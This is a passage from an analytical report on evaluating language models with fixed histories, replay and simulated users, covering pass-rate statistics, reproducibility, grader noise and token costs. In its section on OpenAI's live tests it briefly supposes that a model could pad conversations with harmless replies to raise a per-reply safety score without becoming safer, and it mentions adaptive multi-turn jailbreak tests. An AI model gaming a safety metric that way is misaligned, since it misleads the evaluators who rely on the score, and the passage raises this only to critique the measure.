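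They contrast these low rates with much higher failure rates on published safety tests. On 30 questions about suicide, for example, Ash gave a direct answer 11.27% of the time. We can learn little about simulated users from this contrast, because the "simulations" in the title are fixed test prompts. The test results are also hard to compare with real use. The tests ran without the safety classifier, consisted mainly of risky questions, and counted harmful or direct answers, whereas the audit counted missing crisis resources. A user can receive a helpline number along with a bad reply. The audit adds an estimate of how often one kind of failure occurs among real users who agreed to share their data.

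Live tests are hard to repeat because both the people and the models change. A participant who has solved a maths problem with one assistant can't approach it afresh with another, so each new model needs new people, whose experiences vary widely. When two people in *SimulatorArena* worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point 41.9% of the time. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, one reached the right answer and the other didn't in 35.3% of pairs. Models also become unavailable. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5 as their agent, but Anthropic had retired it.

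Quality control can also change the result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used a judge model to remove participants who had not played their role properly. In a check of 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered good. If such a filter tends to remove confused or careless people, the remaining participants are easier to serve than the public.

### Wrong scores and useful comparisons

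Defenders of simulated users can accept most of this. A tester can choose between two models, or find out what is wrong with one, without knowing the exact success rate that customers would see. Zhou, Sun and colleagues still recommend simulators for broad comparisons and quick, repeatable experiments.

The evidence supports using simulated users to compare models that differ a lot in quality. Every simulator in *SimulatorArena*, including the crude ones, ranked the maths tutors almost as people did. There is much less support for using them to choose between models of similar quality, which is the usual situation near the top of a leaderboard, because a small difference in how the simulator treats two models can exceed the difference in quality between the models.

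A single simulated conversation can be enough to reveal a fault. If an agent cancels the wrong order after clear instructions, the fault is real even if no customer would have written them so politely. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the failures with people, so a developer will find about twice as many plain agent errors in simulated failures as in the same number of failures with people. But they blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, compared with 40.0% in simulation. Simulated users are less likely to reveal how an agent handles someone who misunderstands it or leaves something out, problems that Bean and colleagues found in medical advice. Finding no faults in simulation is therefore weak evidence that people won't encounter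 any.

Simulated users can also help improve a model without matching people exactly. In a live study, agents trained on conversations with the personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* had 23% higher task success with real people than the default agents. However, the same personas were poor substitutes for people in measuring success. In *Sim4IA-Bench*, a benchmark for simulated users of search engines, Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) note that training and evaluation place different demands on a simulator.

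A simulator can also be checked without human ratings, by running it on systems whose relative performance is already known and seeing whether the results match. For a booking assistant, a tester could compare the normal version with one that can't search by city. If the two versions score the same, the simulator is no use for finer comparisons. Passing this test shows only that the simulator can detect a large difference.

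For finer comparisons, Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest running all the tasks with simulators and a smaller set with people, chosen to cover every domain and both easy and hard tasks. The tester then reports whether the ranking stays the same. Using several simulators instead of people is a weaker check, because simulators built on similar models can share the same faults. Most of the general-purpose simulators in their study were too cooperative, so a tester who relied on their agreement would have accepted a success rate that was too high.

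## The same scenarios run both ways

Many comparisons of fixed and live users change the scenarios or the people as well as the protocol, so it is hard to tell which change affected the score. In TurnFlow, Chen and colleagues kept the scenarios the same and changed only the protocol.

### Four protocols on 200 cases

TurnFlow's grader checks only the final reply. The four protocols differ in what comes before it.

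| Protocol | What comes before the final reply | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final-turn scoring | A complete fixed history | 32.5% |
| Replay | User turns from an earlier run, with new replies from the tested model | 35.0% |
| Simulated user (BRIDGE) | User turns that respond to the tested model | 36.5% |
| Template disclosure | The scenario's facts in fixed sentences | 43.5% |

Templates never omit or reword a fact, and they don't adjust its timing to the model's replies. Chen and colleagues think this makes the user's requirements easier to track, and they warn against reading the higher pass rate as a sign of better simulation.

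The other three rates are too close to support any conclusion. With 200 cases per protocol, the 4-point gap between final-turn scoring and BRIDGE has a standard error of about 4.7 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Even template disclosure's 7-point lead over BRIDGE is about 1.4 standard errors.

Because the cases are matched, a paired comparison could be more precise. BRIDGE produced 73 passes and final-turn scoring produced 65. If b cases passed only with BRIDGE and c only with final-turn scoring, then b − c = 8, and the standard error of that difference is roughly √(b + c). Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference if b = 8 and c = 0, but a plausible one if b = 24 and c = 16. We can't tell from the published averages which of these is closer to the actual split.

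Chen and colleagues define replay as using frozen user turns from either a different model or an earlier run of the same model. User turns from a model's own earlier run should fit its new replies fairly well, so a replay average that includes them would understate the harm from mismatches.

### Moving a conversation between models

An average can also stay the same while many individual results change, as long as about as many go up as down. To look for such changes, Chen and colleagues took pairs of models that had opposite results on the same scenario when each talked to BRIDGE. One model, the *source*, supplied its conversation. The other, the *target*, took the test again with that conversation, in one of two ways:

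- The target received the source's user turns one at a time and wrote its own replies, as in replay.
- The target received the source's whole history, including the assistant replies, and wrote only the final reply.

As a control, models also reused conversations of their own.

| What the target received | Source passed, target had failed: now passes | Source failed, target had passed: now fails | Control: result changes with own conversation |
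|---|---|---|---|
| User turns only | 45.8% | 54.2% | 3.6% |
| Whole history | 62.5% | 60.4% | 0.0% |

Chen and colleagues don't give the number of pairs, but all four transfer percentages are consistent with 48 in each direction. If that is right, replaying the source's user turns changed 22 failures into passes and 26 passes into failures. Half of the 96 results changed, yet the overall pass rate would have fallen only from 50% to 46%. With whole histories, 59 results changed and the pass rate would have moved by one point. So the similar averages in the 200-case comparison are not evidence that the protocols agree on individual cases.

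The researchers conclude that a frozen conversation carries something specific to the model that helped produce it. They point out that the results move towards the source's. But the target began with the opposite result and the grader has only two verdicts, so any change would count as a move towards the source.

The pass rates after the transfer are more informative. With whole histories, targets passed 62.5% of the time if the source had passed and 39.6% if it had failed, even though only the targets in the second group had passed on their own. The history therefore predicted the result better than the target's own record did. With about 48 pairs in each group, the 23-point difference is 2.3 standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence.

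With user turns alone, targets passed 45.8% of the time in both groups. The effects of the user turns and the target's own ability may be about equal and cancel out. Or these scenarios may be close to coin tosses for both models, in which case their original disagreement was luck and any new run would change about half the results.

### Whether the controls are comparable

The control may not rule out random variation as the explanation, even though a model's result rarely changed when it reused its own conversation. The pairs were selected for disagreement, but neither the paper nor its appendix explains how the control cases were chosen. If they came from all the scenarios, they would include many that a model almost always passes or almost always fails, and those results would be stable under any protocol.

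A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 3.6% of results change in a rerun across all cases, and that all of this instability comes from coin-toss scenarios. Those must make up 7.2% of the total, because a rerun changes only half of them. Two models will disagree by luck on half of the coin-toss scenarios, or 3.6% of all cases. If they also have real, stable disagreements on another 20%, luck accounts for

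3.6 / (3.6 + 20) ≈ 15%

of the disagreements, and a rerun would change about half of those, or 8%. Selecting for disagreement can therefore double the expected rate of change, but that is still far from the 46–63% in the transfer test.

The 20% is an assumption, but it is probably not too high. In TurnFlow's original results, Kimi-K2.5 passed 49.4% of the "scope creep" scenarios, while six other models each passed fewer than 6%. Kimi's pass/fail results must therefore have differed from each of theirs on more than 40% of these scenarios.

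Grader noise is also an unlikely cause, because Chen and colleagues had run the grader 15 times on the replies of four models and removed every scenario where a verdict changed. That filter doesn't account for variation in the models' replies, but the control does.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the control may not have let the simulated user vary. If it reused the conversation that produced the model's original result, BRIDGE's wording and choices stayed the same. A fresh conversation between BRIDGE and the same model might have changed the result much more often than 3.6% of the time. The transfer test would then show that results depend on the conversation, but not that they depend on which model took part in it. To separate these effects, a tester would need to replay user turns from a second, independent run of the same model.

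The distinction matters little to someone who wants to fix a model's failures, because either way, a failure under replay may be weak evidence that the model would fail with a user who responded to it. The same caution applies to the simulator. When Chen and colleagues swapped the language model inside BRIDGE, four tested models kept the same order and no pass rate moved by more than 4 points. But they report only pass rates for this check, which could hide changes in individual results, as the protocol averages do.

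### The whole scenario in one message

Chen and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a single message containing all the user's facts, constraints and the final request. They did this for 320 cases that models had consistently failed with BRIDGE, 64 from each of the benchmark's five categories, and for 342 cases that models had consistently passed. Half of the failures became passes.

| Category | What the model must do | Failures that became passes | Passes that stayed passes |
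|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful constraints | Keep track of changing facts | 81.2% | 91.0% |
| Constraint collision | Satisfy several limits at once | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| Preference override | Set a habit aside when a firm requirement conflicts with it | 54.7% | 73.0% |
| Scope creep | Object when a plan has grown too large | 34.4% | 55.0% |
| Goal shift | Return to an unresolved decision | 1.6% | 13.6% |

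The researchers say the passes were largely unaffected. That is fair for the first two categories, where a single message mostly makes the task easier by putting the facts in one place, but it isn't true of goal shift, where only 3 of 22 passes remained.

In a goal shift scenario, the user first asks whether a plan is sensible and later asks for help carrying it out, though the original question is still open. For example, a new graduate asks whether a freelance business is viable, and the model finds that the plan doesn't work financially. The graduate then asks for last-minute advice before visiting the first client. In the live conversation, the model's earlier objections are in the history, and it may return to them. The single-message version contains only what the user said, so the model has to find the problem and refuse to move on in the same reply.

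A single-message version can therefore be easier or harder than the conversation, depending on what the scenario tests. Averaging all five categories would hide this, much as the averages hid the changed results in the transfer test.

### Rankings in live and pre-recorded coding tests

TurnFlow's protocol comparison doesn't report separate scores for each model, so it can't show whether a fixed test would rank models incorrectly. Evidence from programming is more favourable to fixed tests. In *ConvCodeWorld*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built a live test and a pre-recorded version of it from the same 1,140 Python problems.

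In the live version, the model writes a program and revises it in response to feedback, for up to ten rounds. The feedback can include compiler errors, test results and comments from GPT-4o, which plays either a novice or an expert. The novice mostly puts the error messages into words. The expert compares the program with a correct solution and suggests changes without revealing the solution.

The pre-recorded version, ConvCodeBench, uses conversations between GPT-4o and a weak model, CodeLlama-7B. At each round, the tested model receives CodeLlama's latest program and the feedback on it, then writes the next version:

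new program = M(problem, CodeLlama's program, feedback on CodeLlama's program)

In the next round, the model being tested starts from CodeLlama's program instead of its own. This applies final-turn scoring at every turn, so the feedback always matches the program it refers to, but the history comes from CodeLlama.

Han and colleagues compared the live and pre-recorded versions on 16 models, using five combinations of feedback and two measures. *Recall* is the share of problems solved within ten rounds, and the other measure also rewards solving them early. The rank correlations between live and pre-recorded scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99.

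These values are high, but the models differed widely in ability. Without feedback, GPT-4o solved 50.8% of the problems and CodeLlama-13B solved 28.4%, so almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly. The correlation is less informative about models of similar quality. When the only feedback besides compiler output came from the expert, the correlation calculated from the published recall scores is 0.82 across all 16 models, but about 0.1 among the seven with the best live scores.

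The three OpenAI models show what went wrong in that condition:

| Model | Solved without feedback | Recall, live | Recall, pre-recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.0% | 89.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.0% | 84.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 50.8% | 82.3% | 86.2% |

GPT-4 was the worst of the three at the first attempt and the best after ten rounds of feedback. ConvCodeBench, the pre-recorded version, put it last, but the three scores are too close to rank the models reliably. GPT-4 probably rose from worst to best because it was better at improving its own program over several rounds. ConvCodeBench can't measure this because a tested model never builds on its previous attempt.

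The correlations also depend on which model's conversations the tester records. Han and colleagues chose CodeLlama because a weak model makes many errors to correct, and they tried two stronger models for comparison. The next table gives the range of recall scores in the same expert-feedback condition for the 14 models that produced none of the recordings.

| Version | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
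|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 69.0% | 86.7% | 17.7 points |
| Recorded with CodeLlama-7B | 73.1% | 86.8% | 13.7 points |
| Recorded with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 85.8% | 89.8% | 4.0 points |
| Recorded with GPT-4 | 91.2% | 92.2% | 1.0 point |

With GPT-4's conversations, the models all score within one point of each other, because GPT-4 has already done most of the work. Sampling error on 1,140 problems is about 0.8 points for a single score, so these scores can't usefully rank the models. This may surprise a tester who used the best available model to create the recordings. Zhu and colleagues also found larger gaps between models after weaker histories in role-play. But larger gaps aren't necessarily accurate. CodeLlama's conversations are useful here because someone checked them against the live test, and a tester with new models or new tasks would have to repeat that check.

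Programming also suits a pre-recorded test unusually well. The goal stays the same, and the model always replies with a program that automatic tests can check. The user never has to answer a question or choose between two offers. A correlation of 0.9 in this setting is therefore weak support for using recordings to compare booking assistants.

*When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) reports less agreement on three other programming datasets. Rankings changed between the static and interactive settings on all three, with each of the four types of feedback. However, "static" here means a single attempt at the complete question, while the interactive versions begin with an incomplete one, so the changes could come from the missing information as well as the feedback.

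### Two tracks for model routers

Some newer benchmarks include both a fixed and a live version from the start. *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this to evaluate *routers*, programs that choose which language model should answer each turn of a conversation. A good router sends easy turns to cheap models and hard ones to better models.

For the fixed track, nine models answered every user turn in 3,996 recorded conversations, always continuing from the recorded history, and a judge model rated each answer. When a router picks a model for a turn, the benchmark looks up that model's rating. The researchers call this "static replay", but in this report's terms it is final-turn scoring at every turn.

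The shared history keeps the number of answers manageable. With nine models and five turns, the benchmark needs 9 × 5 = 45 answers per conversation. If each answer became part of the history for the next turn, there would be 9⁵ = 59,049 possible sequences of models. The drawback is that a poor choice at one turn can't harm the answers at later turns. It affects only what those answers cost, because a model that has already processed part of the conversation is cheaper to use again.

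In the interactive track, a simulated user writes the next question or ends the conversation.

Xue and colleagues publish no results from either track, so it is unknown whether the two rank routers the same way. Their main experiments use a third method, ordinary replay, in which the chosen model's answer enters the history but the recorded user turns stay the same. Their router did best in those experiments, but that doesn't show how it would do with users who respond to the answers.

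One of their measurements suggests that the choice of history could matter. When they removed the earlier conversation, answer quality fell by at least 3 points on a ten-point scale for 58.7% of the WildChat turns they tested. The test removed the user's earlier turns as well as the assistant's, so it doesn't show how often a different assistant reply would have mattered.

In *TwinRouterBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test routers for coding agents on a fixed track and a live track. They label each recorded step with the cheapest class of model that can handle it. For tasks with several steps, they find the label by switching one step to a cheaper model and running the rest of the task to see whether it still succeeds. The fixed track therefore accounts for later consequences, at least for the changes they tried. But the two tracks use different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate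 the effect of the protocol. The live track also has no user turns after the initial request, only the results of the agent's actions.

### OpenAI's change of method

Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI introduced live tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A simulated user, designed to be realistic but adversarial, responds to the model over a long conversation. Earlier tests graded one reply at the end of a fixed dialogue.

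OpenAI gives two main reasons for the change. One is that some problems may appear only over a long exchange, which is an argument for live interaction in particular. The other is that its models were already close to the maximum score on some older tests. That could equally justify a set of harder fixed conversations, and OpenAI still uses such a set alongside the live tests.

The system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking reports that the model did better than earlier models on all the live mental health tests. On the fixed conversations, it was roughly level with GPT-5.2 Thinking overall, with statistically significant improvements only for self-harm and nonviolent illicit activity. The live tests might be more sensitive to improvements in how models handle mental health conversations, but the two sets of tests also differ in their conversations and measures.

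The fixed tests score a conversation by its last reply. The live tests instead report the share of all assistant replies that comply with OpenAI's policies. Let vₜ be 1 if reply t breaks a policy and 0 if it doesn't. For one conversation with n replies, the two scores are

last reply only: 1 − vₙ

every reply: 1 − (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Suppose a model behaves well for 19 replies and then gives dangerous advice in the twentieth. It scores 0% by its last reply and 95% over all replies. If it instead gives the dangerous advice in its third reply and then corrects itself, it scores 100% by its last reply and still 95% over all replies. So a live score of 95% and a fixed score of 80% don't show that the live test is easier if one test scores every reply and the other scores only the last.

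If OpenAI pools the replies, as its description suggests, the measure over all replies also gives more weight to long conversations, so one with 40 replies would count four times as much as one with ten. A model that prolongs conversations with harmless replies could improve its score without becoming safer at the difficult moments.

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI also replaced its older test of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The new attacks last several turns and can adapt to the model's replies. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both did much better than GPT-5.1 on this test, and GPT-5.4 did slightly better than GPT-5.2. The test measures the worst case, so its scores can't be compared with the average over all replies either.

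A model can become safer with adversarial simulated users while a fault becomes more common in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues found that emotional reliance was more common in real traffic with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.2. The two rates come from different periods, so the users may also have changed.

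## Reproducibility, noise and cost

Several comparisons between fixed and live users showed differences of a few points, such as the 4-point gap between final-turn scoring and BRIDGE in TurnFlow. Whether such a gap would reappear depends on which parts of the evaluation the next tester repeats.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

"Reproducible" can mean that every model receives identical inputs, that a rerun gives the same score, or that testers who use a different simulator or different people reach the same conclusion, such as which of two models is better. A test can have one of these properties without the others.

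Only final-turn scoring gives every run the same input. Replay fixes only the user's turns, so the model's earlier replies, which are part of its input, can differ even between two runs of the same model. With a simulated user, everything after the opening turn can change.

Scores can vary between runs even when the inputs are identical. A very stable score may still depend on how one user simulator behaves, so a tester who uses a different one may reach a different conclusion.

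### Where the noise comes from

In a live test, the tested model and the simulated user both sample their messages, and a model used as a grader can score the same transcript differently when run twice. The choice of scenarios is a fourth source of noise, because the tester could have written others.

The tested model alone can make scores vary widely between runs. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of programming tasks with no simulated user. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Standard deviations exceeded 1.5 points even when the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, was set to zero. They warn that a reported improvement of 2–3 points may be noise.

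*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test for agents, varied the simulated user's temperature. The overall pass rate was 71.6% at temperature 0 and 73.0% at temperature 1, with 1,575 trials at each setting. But the pass rate in one domain rose by 15 points, so a stable average is weak evidence that temperature doesn't matter for a particular kind of task.

A tester can measure the grader's noise separately by grading the same saved transcripts several times. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, reports standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points for two agents over three complete reruns, and 0.95 and 0.79 points over three gradings of fixed transcripts. The grader may contribute much of the total noise, but these figures are rough because, with only three runs, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to six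 times it.

### Why reruns remove only part of the noise

For a pass rate p on N independent scenarios with one run each, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

At 50% on 500 scenarios, that is 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points.

Running every scenario several times helps less than one might expect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model's varying answers to one question from the noise due to the choice of questions. If scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ and the tester runs it K times, the variance of the average score is

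[variance of pᵢ across scenarios + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K] / N

In a live test, the second term includes randomness from the simulated user and the grader as well as from the model. Only that term shrinks as K grows.

Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on half of the 500 scenarios and 10% of the time on the rest. The variance between scenarios is then 0.16, and the variance from repeated runs of the same scenario is 0.09/K when averaged over K runs. Running each scenario five times instead of once reduces the standard error from 2.2 to 1.9 points, and more runs cannot bring it below 1.8. Running 2,500 different scenarios once each would take the same number of runs and reduce it to 1.0.

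The first term disappears if the tester cares only about these particular scenarios, for example because they are all the bookings an assistant has to handle. But adding runs or scenarios will not correct a simulator that consistently reveals facts too early.

### Comparing two models

When two models take the same scenarios, the tester should use a paired comparison, as with TurnFlow's protocols, so that scenarios that are hard for both models don't add noise to the measured difference between them.

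Suppose model A passes 270 of 500 scenarios and model B passes 250. If the tester treats the results as independent, the 4-point gap has a standard error of 3.2 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose A alone passed 40 scenarios, B alone passed 20, and both models had the same result on the other 440. The standard error is then about √60 = 7.7 scenarios, or 1.5 points, and the gap is unlikely to be chance.

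Models usually disagree more often than that. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single score. With 500 scenarios and a score of 50%, both are about 2.2 points. By this rule, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points needs about 4,900 scenarios, each run once.

Averaging over several runs is more useful here than for a single score, because once pairing has removed most of the shared difficulty, much of the remaining noise usually comes from the models' varying answers. Wang gives figures for HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, at about 50% accuracy:

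| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Final-turn scoring suits paired comparisons because both models continue the same history. With a simulated user, the models share only the scenario. One may get a helpful user turn and the other a confusing one, and pairing can't cancel that difference. A live test will therefore often need more runs to compare two models with the same precision.

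### Success in every run

An average doesn't show whether a model succeeds consistently. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all k runs of a scenario succeed, averaged over scenarios. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for one scenario is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

If the booking succeeds in six of eight runs, pass^1 is 75%. The eight runs form 28 pairs, of which 15 contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%. They also form 70 groups of four, of which 15 contain four successes, so pass^4 is 21%.

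On τ-bench's retail tasks, gpt-4o succeeded about 61% of the time in a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was below 25%. If it had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time. Two models with the same average success rate can have very different pass^8 scores. A model that always succeeds on 60% of scenarios and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 60%, while one with a 60% chance on every scenario has a pass^8 of 1.7%.

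In a live test, an unreliable simulated user also lowers pass^k. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, the simulator made critical errors in 13% of conversations. If errors occurred at random at that rate, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 0.87⁸, or about 33%. Errors that recur in the same few scenarios would lower pass^8 less.

### Changing the simulator's model

When Chen and colleagues changed the model inside BRIDGE, no pass rate moved by more than 4 points. But with 100 scenarios, a pass rate has a standard error of almost 5 points, so the check could rule out only large effects.

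*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, also describes its simulator as stable, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points across user models on its main measure. But the same agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5% with GPT-5, so scores can differ by more than 5 points between two reasonable user models even when the standard deviation is small.

By contrast, *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found that average success across four domains ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which of seven models simulated the user. The agent was always GPT-5.5, and the 375 tasks, all from the τ-bench family, stayed the same.

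| Domain | Tasks | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 114 | 83.3% | 96.5% |
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 92.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 58.8% | 88.6% |
| Banking | 97 | 41.2% | 45.8% |

Each task had only one run per simulator, but the retail range is more than five standard errors wide. Much of that range comes from one poor simulator, GPT-5.4-mini, and without it the range shrinks to about 17 points in retail and 12 in airline. That is still much more variation than in TurnFlow, probably because BRIDGE's fixed rules determine choices that τ-bench leaves to the language model.

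An agent can get the same score with two user simulators that test it differently. In telecom, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with either Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the user, but Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in 47.4% of its conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. Across all the simulators, the most common fault was giving facts before the agent had asked for them. This hardly affected success, but in successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the simulator did this.

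Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent, so they can't show whether the ranking of agents would change. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), which tests assistants that offer help without being asked, paired four assistants with three simulated users. Success rates ranged from 13% to 26% with Claude as the user and from 11% to 44% with Qwen. The Claude assistant had the highest share of accepted offers with all three users, though its share varied from 49.5% to 80.0% depending on the user.

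Researchers can check a live study by repeating it with a new group of people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited three separate groups for the same 165 tasks to tell stable findings from peculiarities of one group. Some conclusions, however, should change with the user. In the role-play benchmark PALATE, Zhu and colleagues found that the best system depended on which user's simulator was talking to it, which may reflect real differences in taste.

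### What to freeze and publish

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus. To repeat an evaluation, another tester needs the scenarios, the grader, and the simulator's exact model version, prompts and sampling settings. A product name alone is not enough, because it may refer to a different model a few months later. Yao and colleagues give a dated version, gpt-4-0613, and a temperature of 1.0.

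Small changes to a simulator's prompt can affect how the simulated user behaves. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, rewrote its simulator's prompt to specify the order of the customer's actions and when to hand control back to the agent. The simulated user broke the protocol in 4 of 50 tasks with the old prompt, for example by giving several approvals at once, and in none with the new one. The numbers are small, but a description such as "we prompted a model to act as a customer" would not show the difference between the two prompts.

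Testers should record the settings that actually applied, which may differ from the ones they intended. Jain and Sandhu disclose that Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking because their program didn't pass that setting on. They also give the exact version of the τ²-bench code and list their two changes to it.

Transcripts let others regrade the conversations, look for simulator faults and measure the grader's noise, but they can't be used to test a new model live. If the provider withdraws a hosted simulator model, nobody can add results under the old conditions. The tester has to choose a new simulator and rerun the older models for comparison, and some of those models may also be unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 was when Seshadri and colleagues chose their agent.

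When Chen and colleagues revised TurnFlow, they updated the simulator's model, the grader's model and some of the scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average over the five categories rose from 36.9% to 49.4%, and they warn against interpreting such changes as improvements in the models. If both simulators are still available, a tester can run several models with each and measure the shift. But the shift may differ between models, so the tester can't rely on subtracting one number from all the new scores to make them comparable with the old ones.

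A simulator with downloadable weights avoids this dependence on a provider. Zhu and colleagues trained their simulators from an open-weight Qwen model and froze them before testing 16 systems. *SimLab* (Bernard, Balog and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that stores each simulator in a container, along with the software it needs to run, and saves the configurations and conversations. But a simulator in a container still depends on a provider if it calls a hosted model.

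### Counting the tokens

Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. Suppose a conversation has ten user turns and every message is 300 tokens long.

In final-turn scoring, the model reads ten user turns and nine assistant replies once, which is 19 × 300 = 5,700 tokens. Under replay, it reads one message before its first reply, three before its second and 19 before its tenth:

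300 × (1 + 3 + … + 19) = 30,000 tokens

A simulated user needs nine more calls if the scenario supplies the opening turn. It reads two messages before its first call, four before its second and 18 before its ninth:

300 × (2 + 4 + … + 18) = 27,000 tokens

These totals exclude grading and the simulator's instructions, which it rereads on every call. The totals grow roughly with the square of the number of turns, so doubling a conversation's length requires about four times as much reading.

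*Caching* reduces the price of this rereading. The provider stores the processed start of the conversation and charges much less for it when the next call repeats it. If caching works on every call, 5,700 of the 30,000 tokens under replay are new and the rest come from the cache. For the simulated user, 5,400 of 27,000 are new.

### Current prices

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input. For its 5.1 models, Anthropic charges 25% more than the input price for cache writes, and the table applies the same surcharge here as an assumption. The simulated user is the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, for which OpenAI lists $2 for input, $10 for output and $0.20 for cached input. The 25% surcharge for its cache writes is also an assumption.

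| Protocol | Tokens read | Tokens written | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-turn scoring | 5,700 | 300 | $0.06 | No saving on a single run |
| Replay | 30,000 | 3,000 | $0.36 | $0.18 |
| Simulated user, both sides | 57,000 | 5,700 | $0.44 | $0.23 |

With caching, 500 conversations cost about $91 to replay and about $113 to run with a simulated user. Final-turn scoring costs about $29. At the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, one replay costs $0.45 without caching and $0.25 with it.

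Reasoning can easily cost more than these differences, because providers charge for it as output. If Fable 5.2 writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each of its ten replies, that adds $0.40 to the cost of a conversation.

Measured figures suggest that the estimate for the simulated user is somewhat low. In Jain and Sandhu's experiments, simulators read an average of 26,000 to 58,000 tokens per conversation and cost between $0.006 and $0.18. Long instructions also raise the agent's cost. When Yao and colleagues tested gpt-4o in 2024, input made up 95.9% of that cost, mainly because of the store's policy and the tool descriptions.

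Final-turn scoring also saves money on repeated runs, because every run begins with the same history and later runs can read all of it from the cache. Eight runs of one conversation cost about $0.16, compared with $1.81 for eight live conversations, which diverge after the first reply. Final-turn scoring also suits batch processing, for which Anthropic charges half price on its 5.1 models, because a tester can submit all the histories together. In a replay or live test, each call has to wait for the previous reply.

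Human participants cost far more than simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35–40 minutes for four conversations, or about 9–10 minutes each. At the $16 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human graders, that is $2.33–2.67 per conversation, before recruitment fees and the tested model's own tokens. Pay alone for 500 conversations would be about $1,170–1,330, more than ten times the price of simulating them.

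Writing a test can cost more than running it. Annotators spent 73.6 minutes on each MultiChallenge conversation. At the same hourly rate, that time would cost almost $20, enough to pay for about 340 runs of the ten-turn example with final-turn scoring.
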